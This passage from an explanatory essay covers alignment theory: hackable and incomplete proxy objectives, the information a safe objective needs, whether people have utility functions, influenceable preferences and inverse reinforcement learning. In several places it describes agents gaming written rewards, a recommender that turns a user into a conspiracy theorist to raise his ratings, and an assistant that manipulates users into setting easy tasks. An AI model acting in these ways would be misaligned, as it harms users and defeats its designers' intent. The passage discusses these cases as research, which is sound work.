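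A planner is more likely to choose a wrongly rated state as the number of states grows. Suppose the same kind of error affects one entry in 1,000 at the junction with 20 switches, so that about 1,000 entries are wrong and about 100 of those exceed 0.9. If no correct entry is that high, a perfect planner is almost certain to choose a setting whose rating is wrong. That setting is close to random, and a random setting of 20 railway switches is unlikely to be safe. Real errors are not independent in this way. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that training favours simple functions, which would make isolated spikes rarer, but they don't have a model of how much rarer.

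Skalse and colleagues cite one study that offers some evidence on whether training finds bad policies. Researchers deliberately wrote imperfect reward functions by hand and trained agents on them. In five of nine settings, the agents did well on the written reward at the expense of the intended one. That is often enough to worry about, though flaws designed for a study may not be typical.

### Leaving something out

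Leaving something out of the objective is a more common mistake than including a wrong entry. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people care about and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited.

Their example is a content recommendation service. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because the other two are harder to measure.

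Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and quality, the attributes it measures, the total rises until it reaches 20, when all four are at 5. The system continues because its own score is still rising, and it stops when revenue and quality are at 7.1 and the other two are at 0, for a total of 14.1. Researchers have seen the same rise and fall with objectives learned from human judgements.

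Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so it would not yet have maximised its objective.

Whether that outcome is bad depends on what people lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level. This holds, for example, if each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it requires. The second is that some attribute omitted from the objective can fall low enough.

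In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that these conditions are both too weak and too strong. Suppose people care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and the true utility is *x* + *y*. Neither can go below 0, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. A machine that maximises only happiness ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. If the world started at *x* = *y* = 3, with a total of 6, people are worse off. If it started at *x* = *y* = 2, with a total of 4, they are slightly better off, because beauty can't fall below 0. Yet the condition about pushing the world too far holds in both cases. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get.

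Neth proposes replacing it with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually does more harm than doing nothing. The world that starts at 3 and 3 meets it, but the one that starts at 2 and 2 does not. This condition is more useful because a designer can check it for a particular omission, for example by asking whether people would accept a world with no diversity of content in exchange for any feasible amount of revenue. But the result does not show how soon the harm begins.

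Neth also points out that leaving out attributes is only one way to simplify. A proxy could include everything that matters but get the weights wrong. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant whose machine scores both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. A combination of the two is efficient if neither can be increased without reducing the other. Every efficient combination maximizes some objective that rewards both, even the combination with the most meals and no satisfaction. So a complete list of attributes isn't enough without the right weights. Again, this shows only that bad objectives exist, and the machine still chooses an efficient combination.

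Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine could hold every omitted attribute constant, or people could keep replacing the proxy, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. In their model, combining the two leads to the best possible state. Neth replies that both require people to keep track of attributes they left out because they couldn't measure them.

### Hackable proxies

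Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens when the proxy is maximized. Since real training usually stops short of that, Skalse and colleagues ask whether any improvement on the proxy could lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of them.

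That second proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. If the robot switches from cleaning only the attic to cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9, the expected proxy reward falls from 1 to 0.9, while the expected true reward rises from 1 to 1.9. Randomising lets the robot trade a small loss on one room for a large gain on another, and a proxy that ignores the second room ranks every such trade wrongly.

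Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions assigns every policy the same value. The same holds when the policies are limited to those that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic. A less trivial unhackable proxy is guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite. They conclude that a reward for a narrow task is bound to be hackable as a proxy for everything people value.

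The definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy values each at 1. This proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning only the kitchen (1), when their true values are 2.5 and 3. But a robot that maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is what the owner wants. The definition also counts excellent policies with a low proxy reward, even though training would be unlikely to find them. For a robot learning to wash dishes, one such policy might be to solve climate change.

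*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts a less strict definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues. The definition starts from a reference policy, such as the system's current behaviour. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, but maximising it leads to a lower true reward than the policy already achieves. By that standard, a cleaning robot that ends up cleaning the whole house does not have a hackable objective.

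### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a minimum number of bits that designers would have to specify for an objective to be safe. In their model, a very capable agent knows how the world works and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes.

They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold, *V*, set somewhere between the values achieved by two agents. The first acts without knowing anything about the world or people's wishes. It is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The second knows the world well but maximises an objective unrelated to people's wishes. It is dangerous because it can rearrange the world to suit that objective.

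To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about what people want:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

Here *q* is the average value of maximising an unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The number *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible worlds, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The part in brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*p* is there because the agent may be unable to reach a given good outcome, so the objective has to identify enough others.

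Suppose *V* is 0.5, *q* is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million. The bracket comes to about 4 bits, and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is tiny for a modern AI system. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitively large. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative guesses, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe objective is infeasible.

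The formula also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one train crash is bad gives no information about another. People's preferences are far more regular. In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues group outcomes that have the same value, and *p* becomes the chance of reaching a group. If "no trains collide" were a single group, a capable agent could nearly always reach it, and the minimum would shrink to a few bits. They reply that similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together, in which case grouping would not raise *p* by much. How far the theorem applies to real objectives depends largely on which description is more accurate.

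Marklund and colleagues' most practical result is about weaker agents. Suppose a penalty keeps the agent close to the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the world. They prove that, however few bits the designer provides, some proxy and penalty strength let the agent do better than those uninformed policies, provided only that some of those policies suit the real world better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law: too much capability is catastrophic, too little is useless, and an amount in between is valuable.

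The theorem guarantees that a good amount of optimisation exists but doesn't identify it. Training already imposes some limit, because no model satisfies its objective perfectly. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) attribute this to limited network size, finite data, and training that stops before it reaches the optimum. They don't regard these errors as a safeguard, because each one adds to the gap between what the developers intended and what the model does. They argue that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is too much, so general-purpose AI needs a deliberate limit.

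Neth considers the simplest method, which is to maximise the best available proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and try to write a better proxy. This is much easier for people than writing down their values, because they only have to notice a decline. But harm may appear long after the optimisation that caused it, and a decline may have other causes. The method also works only if the machine lets people switch it off.

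## Whether people have a utility function

A person might not have a utility function. The railway junction and the other examples of bad objectives all depended on the assumption that there was a true utility function, which the designers had failed to write down.

The claim that a person has a utility function to hand over rests on four premises:

- Their preferences obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
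- Those preferences exist before anyone asks about them.
- They stay the same while a machine acts on them.
- They cover everything that matters to the person.

### Choices that break the axioms

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample to the independence axiom. In one version, which uses 100 lottery tickets, people choose between A and B, then between C and D.

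| Ticket drawn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| 2–11 | 1 million | 5 million | 1 million | 5 million |
| 12–100 | 1 million | 1 million | 0 | 0 |

Many people pick A, which guarantees a million. They then pick D, because a 10% chance of five million looks better than an 11% chance of one million. No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that

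u(1m) > 0.10 × u(5m) + 0.89 × u(1m), so 0.11 × u(1m) > 0.10 × u(5m)

and preferring D to C means that 0.10 × u(5m) > 0.11 × u(1m).

Allais thought these choices were reasonable. At a conference in Paris in 1952 he put a problem like this to the statistician Leonard Savage, who made the same choices even though they broke an axiom of his own theory. Savage later reasoned that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options in each pair, so they can't be a reason to prefer one option to the other. Without those tickets the two choices are identical. He changed his answer and called his original answer a mistake.

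Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 subjects an Allais problem, showed them an argument against the choices they had made, and let them choose again. Violations were still the most common pattern afterwards. But the sample was small and no money was at stake.

At the University of Osnabrück, 147 people later took the same test for real money, earning about 13 euros on average. Sixty of them violated Savage's version of the independence axiom before reading any argument, and 61 did afterwards. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of its 60 readers, and Allais's persuaded 31 of its 87.

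A violation rate of about 41% is less impressive than it may seem, since people who chose by tossing coins would violate the axiom half the time. The direction of the violations is more informative. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and the reverse, as careless choices would be. After the arguments, 50 people chose Allais's pattern and 11 chose the reverse.

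Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they would like their choices to follow, and 83% wanted to follow Savage's axiom. Three-quarters of those people then broke it. When the experimenters pointed out the conflict, 34% of them changed their choices, 16% gave up the axiom, and half did neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that most violations are mistakes.

How often the paradox appears depends on the stakes and the presentation. *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* describes it as robust, at least for large sums of money presented in the standard way. Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues (2022) reviewed the experiments and called it fragile, because it tends to appear when payoffs are large and hypothetical.

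Tversky (1969) tested transitivity with five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each of the others raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, down to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. A shaded part of a disc showed the chance of winning, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Most of the eight subjects tended to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last. Their preferences therefore ran in a circle. Tversky had picked these eight from 18 students because they showed this tendency in a trial session, so the result doesn't show how common such circles are.

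Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They found that many of the results are consistent with transitive preferences that vary from moment to moment. Suppose a person ranks three gambles A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A another third, and C-A-B the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but over many trials the person picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. This explanation keeps preferences transitive but gives the person several rankings, and a machine would have to decide which one to serve.

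### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects completeness. She argues that a person can find two options "on a par", which is different from preferring one or being indifferent between them. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains her argument using a choice of desserts.

Someone has tasted apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier than the other. They find the pie tastier with whipped cream. If the pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, any small improvement to the pie, such as the cream, would make it tastier than the sorbet. But even with the cream, the person may find neither dessert tastier. So the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty, although neither was tastier than the other.

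No utility function can represent these preferences. The pie with cream must score higher than the plain pie, so any score for the sorbet puts it above or below at least one of them.

Chang chose an example about taste to block the objection that the person doesn't know which dessert they like better. The person has tasted both desserts and is the authority on how good they taste. A critic could still say that people's sense of tastiness is coarse, so the sorbet might be slightly tastier than both pies without the person noticing. The dessert example can't rule this out, but the explanation becomes less plausible as the improvement grows. Someone torn between two careers, for example, may remain torn after one employer raises the salary noticeably.

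*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites two experiments, by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Luca Rigotti (2023), as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. It also discusses the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's argument that such people can be exploited. Someone holding the pie with cream might swap it for the sorbet, since they prefer neither, and then swap the sorbet for plain pie, which is worse than what they started with. Elliott Thornley (2023) answers that they can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, so they would keep the sorbet. Following this rule requires them to remember earlier offers but not to complete their preferences.

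Incomplete preferences can mislead a machine that learns from choices. Suppose a person must choose between two desserts at a time, over many trials. They pick sorbet over plain pie half the time and sorbet over pie with cream half the time, but they always pick pie with cream over plain pie. A learner that treats an even split as a sign of equal value would conclude from the first two comparisons that all three desserts are equally good, which the third comparison contradicts.

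Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. A person who has to choose between options they can't compare may reverse their choice the next time, and so look irrational to the learner. People who compare a chatbot's answers for training usually have to pick one and can't say that the two are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the learner should stop assuming completeness.

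Benavoli and colleagues also argue against the continuity axiom in some cases. If an instruction to shut down has absolute priority over a machine's other tasks, then no amount of success at those tasks can make up for ignoring it. A single real-valued utility function can't express this priority for tasks whose value has no upper limit. They instead use an ordered list of utilities, in which a later one counts only if the earlier ones are tied.

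### Preferences that depend on the question

If a person has a utility function before anyone asks about it, two ways of asking should give the same answer. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) compared people's choices between bets with the prices they put on them. One bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

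Subjects first chose between the bets in several pairs like this one. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 subjects priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

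The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) tried to explain the result away and considered 13 possible explanations, including that subjects had no reason to think carefully and that the experimenters were psychologists. But paying subjects according to their answers didn't remove the reversals. Among people who chose the safer bet, the share of reversals was 56% without such payments and 70% with them.

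A common explanation is that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds, whereas people who are choosing give the odds more weight. If so, the way the question is asked helps create the preference.

Plott later proposed that people have underlying preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them. James Cox and Grether (1996) found support for this idea in market-like experiments, where the anomalies disappeared as subjects competed and saw the results. But Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer (2009) found that market experience eliminated some anomalies and created new ones. Even if practice reveals stable preferences between small bets, people rarely get to practise choosing a career or a medical treatment.

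Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) found that an irrelevant number affected how much people would pay for ordinary goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that price for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of the students with the highest digits would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest digits.

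The students' rankings were much more sensible than their prices. Nearly all of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and a rare wine above an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this combination "coherent arbitrariness". It is a problem for the standard model because a planner needs more than the order of the outcomes, as the café example showed.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. Oscar Bergman and colleagues (2010) also found that the irrelevant number had an effect, but Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only a very weak effect for common goods and none for lotteries. The evidence for preference reversals is much stronger than the evidence that a random number can triple a price.

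People also invent goals. In an experiment by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz (2023), four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump. Most children told to get a pencil took an easy one, but those invited to make up a game for getting a pencil tended to jump for a high one.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, takes this experiment as evidence that people create objectives and then pursue them efficiently. He proposes a design for machines that do the same. The agent scores a possible goal by

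U = V − V̂

where V is the discounted reward it would really get by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is the reward it currently expects. If an agent expects 0.2 from a goal that would bring 0.9, the goal scores 0.7. Once the agent has learned to reach it, V̂ rises to 0.9 and the score falls to 0, so the agent moves on to something else. The formula would explain why people lose interest in a maze they have solved. Gershman has not yet turned it into a practical algorithm, and experiments have still to test how well it predicts people's choices of goals.

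### Preferences that change

People tend to underestimate how much their preferences will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) asked some people what they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and the average answer was $129. They asked others what they would pay to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier, and the average was $80. The study compared different groups of people, but it suggests that a machine can't rely on people to warn it that their tastes will change.

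In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah accepted that if different life experiences would give a person different values, that is a good reason to think the search for their true utility function is doomed. The objection applies to any machine that maximises one utility function on the person's behalf. One partial answer is to start from the person as they are now and treat everything that has happened to them so far as part of them. But their values may still depend on what happens next, including which arguments they hear first.

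The problem is even harder if the machine can change the person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) modifies the Markov decision process to allow for this. It replaces the single reward function R with a family, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The machine's actions can change both θ and the state of the world.

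In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes this at first and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates it +100. Showing him conspiracy theories for *n* steps gives a total of −100 + 100(*n* − 1), which from three steps on is more than the 0 for showing him nothing. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly have this kind of objective, because they add up clicks as users make them.

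The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them. No policy is best by both standards, so the designer has to choose whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make that choice.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The machine changes people so that they are easier to please |
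| The person's at the end | Influence can pay off within a single step |
| The person's at the start | The machine stops them from changing their mind |
| The one they would have had without the machine | It can't help them improve on that course, and may still influence them |
| The person's at each moment, but the machine must leave the course of their views unchanged | It may be able to do almost nothing |
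| The person's at the next step only | The machine offers clickbait and ignores the later loss of trust |
| One version that the designer selects | Someone has to decide which version is right |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must find the machine at least as good as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

Serving a person's initial preferences can keep him in a life he hates, even though it looks safest because the machine gains nothing directly by changing them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The machine can motivate him to become one, but once he lives as a poet he hates it, which is scored as −10 per step. If the machine serves his original ambition, it will make him a poet and keep him one.

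The examples use invented numbers and don't measure how often real systems behave like this, but they show that the mathematics doesn't determine which Bob to serve. The same numbers could describe a student who dislikes the first lessons in a subject and later values them, and many people would approve of the influence in that case.

Some changes in preference are easier to accommodate. If a patient wants a treatment until they learn that it doesn't work, a machine can serve the preference they would have with better information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats this as a partial solution, because other changes don't come from learning facts. Someone may take up an art in order to come to love it, or lower their hopes to fit a life with few opportunities, without either the earlier or the later preference being better informed.

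Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change even though they have no theory of how best to do it. They suggest that a machine could learn acceptable compromises too. That would be useful, but it would mean giving up the standard model's aim of finding the best policy for a given objective.

### What a ranking leaves out

A person could have complete and stable preferences that still failed to cover what matters to them. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, where they attribute four theses to what they call the preferentist approach:

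1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, so researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as well as possible.
4. It is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

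One can accept some of these theses and reject others, and few researchers would defend them all without qualification. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 research papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. But they collected these papers by following citations to four influential ones, all about training language models or other agents on human feedback, so their sample favours work that uses preferences.

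Apart from the evidence of bias and incompleteness, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the first thesis because preferences result from reasons, which involve values such as honesty, beauty and health. A ranking of options leaves out these reasons, so it gives little help with an option the person has never considered. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person judges the options by each value separately, weighs those judgements against one another where possible, and then acts on the resulting ranking, even if it has gaps.

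*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships. The ranking is the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Addiction and passing fads also affect choices, and a record of choices doesn't show which ones they affected. Economists have tried to remove such influences by excluding choices that people made while addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody has to decide which conditions to exclude, and the preferences don't determine that.

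Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent why a person cares about something and how their values support one another. An assistant with such a model could work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. A defender of utility functions could also reply, correctly, that a function over detailed enough outcomes can give different scores to work done from ambition and work done under pressure. But someone has to find those scores, and observing a person's choice of career alone won't reveal them.

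One objection to the second thesis is that expected utility theory does not determine which basic preferences are acceptable, as the paperclip example showed. Another is that maximising expected utility can require an impossible amount of computation. A machine may also be safer if it has no preference between some outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that is rewarded for completing whatever task its user sets, which gives it an incentive to manipulate the user into setting easy tasks. They suggest making it compare only outcomes in which the user sets the same tasks at the same times, so that it has no preference about what those tasks are. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to build this at scale.

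"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, rather than the preferences of one person or the aggregated preferences of many. The people affected by each kind of system would negotiate its norms. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant would be unsure what its user wants, help with a hard choice without claiming to know the answer, and let the user's values develop without manipulating them. It might also refuse to harm other people on the user's behalf.

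A language model that can write copyrighted stories illustrates the problem of combining preferences. Most users might say they would enjoy this feature, so adding up their answers would favour allowing it. But a fair procedure might give copyright holders a veto, and the users themselves might agree to that on reflection.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current training already partly works this way. People who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying what they would like for themselves. So their judgements are evidence about a standard for assistants.

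The proposal sets a more modest target, but developers still have to specify it. "A good assistant" is no easier to define than "what the user wants", and people disagree about what one is. The assistant still has to work out what each user is trying to do, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. If developers train it by scoring how well its answers meet the norms, that score becomes a proxy objective. The clearest advantage is that a role limits what the assistant should attempt, so a mistake about a user's values need not affect the user's whole life.

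### Utility functions over whole histories

Defenders of utility functions can answer many of these objections by assigning utilities to complete histories of what happens and what the person does, rather than to desserts or sums of money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A then no longer violates transitivity, because "getting A after being offered B" and "getting A after being offered C" are different outcomes. The Allais choices also become consistent if winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than winning nothing otherwise.

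A utility function can represent any complete ranking of a finite set of histories, because the worst can score 1, the next 2, and so on. We can also construct a utility function that makes a person's behaviour optimal without knowing anything about their values, by assigning 1 to every history in which they do exactly what they in fact do and 0 to every other history. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One explanation is that they like apples better than oranges, and another is that they assign a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. The second explanation fits the data perfectly but doesn't help predict what they would want from a shop that sells pears.

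The reply keeps the mathematical form of the theory but removes most of its content, because a theory that fits any behaviour can't predict any particular behaviour. If a utility function makes everything a person does optimal, a machine can't use it to help them do better. A useful function has to be restricted, for example to outcomes the person could recognise as worth caring about. Once it is restricted, the experimental violations are again evidence against people having one.

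In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah uses the construction for a more limited purpose, to answer the common objection that humans have no true utility function because they contradict themselves. He replies that one could in principle rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best one, and find a utility function for which it is optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. It would describe what the person ought to do, so their actual mistakes are no objection to it.

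Another commenter replied that this is as obscure as the original idea, because nobody knows how to define "best" without relying on the same difficult judgements. Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively. His argument also assumes a complete ranking, which Chang denies. A ranking of histories also doesn't show how much better one history is than another, which a planner needs in order to choose under uncertainty.

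A similar construction works for preferences that change. Gershman points out that any agent that picks its own goals can be redescribed as an agent with one fixed reward function, if the state of the world includes whatever determines its choice of goal. He still treats choosing a goal and planning for it as separate levels, because planning is easier once the goal is fixed. Carroll and colleagues note that Bob's state of mind can also be made part of the state of the world, so that one function scores every combination, but somebody must still decide whether the converted Bob's enjoyment counts for or against the system that converted him.

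### Mistakes and missing answers

A different reply is that the experimental results are correct but don't show what people's goals are. Someone who makes Allais's choices might have an ordinary utility function and a planner that gives too much weight to certainty. Savage described his own case this way.

The Osnabrück experiment suggests that this is true of some violations. Most people who had made the reverse of Allais's choices, a pattern nobody defends, changed their choices after reading Savage's argument. Allais's pattern became more common. This is partly because the experimenters gave arguments for Allais's pattern and none for the reverse, but it is also what one would expect if only the reverse choices were plain mistakes.

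Someone whose preferences reverse may have a utility function and be making mistakes, but that possibility makes the function harder to find. If a person chooses the safer of two bets and puts a higher price on the riskier one, at least one of the answers may be a mistake, but an observer can't tell which from the answers alone. Observers will infer different utility functions depending on whether they trust the choice or the price.

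Some defenders of utility functions go further and argue that people must have real values of some kind. Calling a choice biased implies that the person would have done better to choose differently, and without real values it is unclear what could make the choice wrong. People do regret and correct their choices, so this is a serious objection to the claim that human values are nothing more than behaviour.

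But a person can make a wrong choice without having a complete utility function. Someone who prefers pie with cream but takes it plain when both are free has made a mistake, even if they can't say how either compares with sorbet. The last row of Carroll and colleagues' table uses the same idea, since a policy is clearly worse if every version of the person would rate it lower. People can have many firm preferences like these and still be unable to compare other options.

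Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Choosing a third country that is both poorer and less free would be a mistake. But the person may have no preference between the first two for a machine to discover, even if it had unlimited data about that person.

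## Inferring an objective from behaviour

People who can't state their preferences still show some of them in what they do. Someone who walks past three cafés to reach a fourth probably likes the fourth best. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes this kind of inference by calculation.

In the equation p(R) = π, the standard model computes π from a given R. In IRL, the learner instead observes π, assumes it knows the planner *p*, and solves for R. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of the task, which is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment.

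Researchers studied this question before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace it to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a controller's cost function by watching it act optimally. Economists took up similar problems in the 1970s.

### Solving for the reward

Andrew Ng and Russell brought the problem into machine learning with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the simplest case the observer knows the whole policy, the policy is optimal, and rewards depend only on the state. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives their condition for a reward function to fit such a policy:

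(P^π − P^a)(I − γP^π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

R lists the reward for each state. P^π is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, P^a is the same table when it takes action *a* instead, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP^π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state when the agent keeps to its policy. Multiplying those values by P^π gives the expected value of the next state, and multiplying them by P^a gives the expected value after one departure from the policy. So the condition is that no single departure raises the expected value of the next state. Checking single departures is enough because a policy that none of them can improve is optimal.

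Suppose someone in a flat with a kitchen and a hall always goes from the hall to the kitchen and then stays there. Let *k* and *h* be the rewards for a step in the kitchen and the hall, and let γ be the discount factor. The long-run value is k/(1 − γ) in the kitchen and h + γk/(1 − γ) in the hall. The difference is k − h, so the behaviour is optimal if k ≥ h. Kitchen and hall rewards of 1 and 0 meet this condition, as do 100 and 99, or −3 and −7.

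A reward of zero in every state also satisfies the condition, for any policy in any environment, because the left-hand side is then zero. Someone who cares about nothing has no reason to change what they are doing. The same is true of any reward that is equal in every state.

Ng and Russell's remedy, restated in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025), is to choose the reward function that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. A cap limits the size of each reward, and a penalty weighted by λ discourages large ones. In the flat, with a cap of 1, the learner maximises 2(k − h) − λ(|k| + |h|). If λ is below 2, the kitchen gets a reward of 1 and the hall gets −1, but if λ is above 2, both get zero, which is the solution the method was meant to avoid. The behaviour shows only that k ≥ h, and the exact values depend on the designer's choice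 of cap and λ.

### Boltzmann choice and the cake example

People are also less consistent than this method requires. If someone picks cake three times and salad once from the same menu, all four choices can be optimal only if cake and salad have equal utility, which doesn't explain why the person picked cake more often.

Ramachandran and Amir instead treat the person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. The probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s* is

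P(a | s, R) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / (the sum of e^(βQ(s, a′)) over all available actions a′)

Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. The inverse temperature β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

Bayes' theorem then turns choices into beliefs about the reward function:

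P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the learner's belief before seeing any choices. P(choices | R) is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of all the choices. The result, P(R | choices), is the posterior.

Suppose cake is worth 0 and salad is worth either +1 or −1. The two values are equally likely at first, and β is 1. If salad is worth −1, the person picks cake with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. If it is worth +1, they pick cake with probability 0.27. The person then chooses cake three times.

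| Times cake chosen | Probability that salad is worth −1 | Expected value of salad |
|---|---|---|
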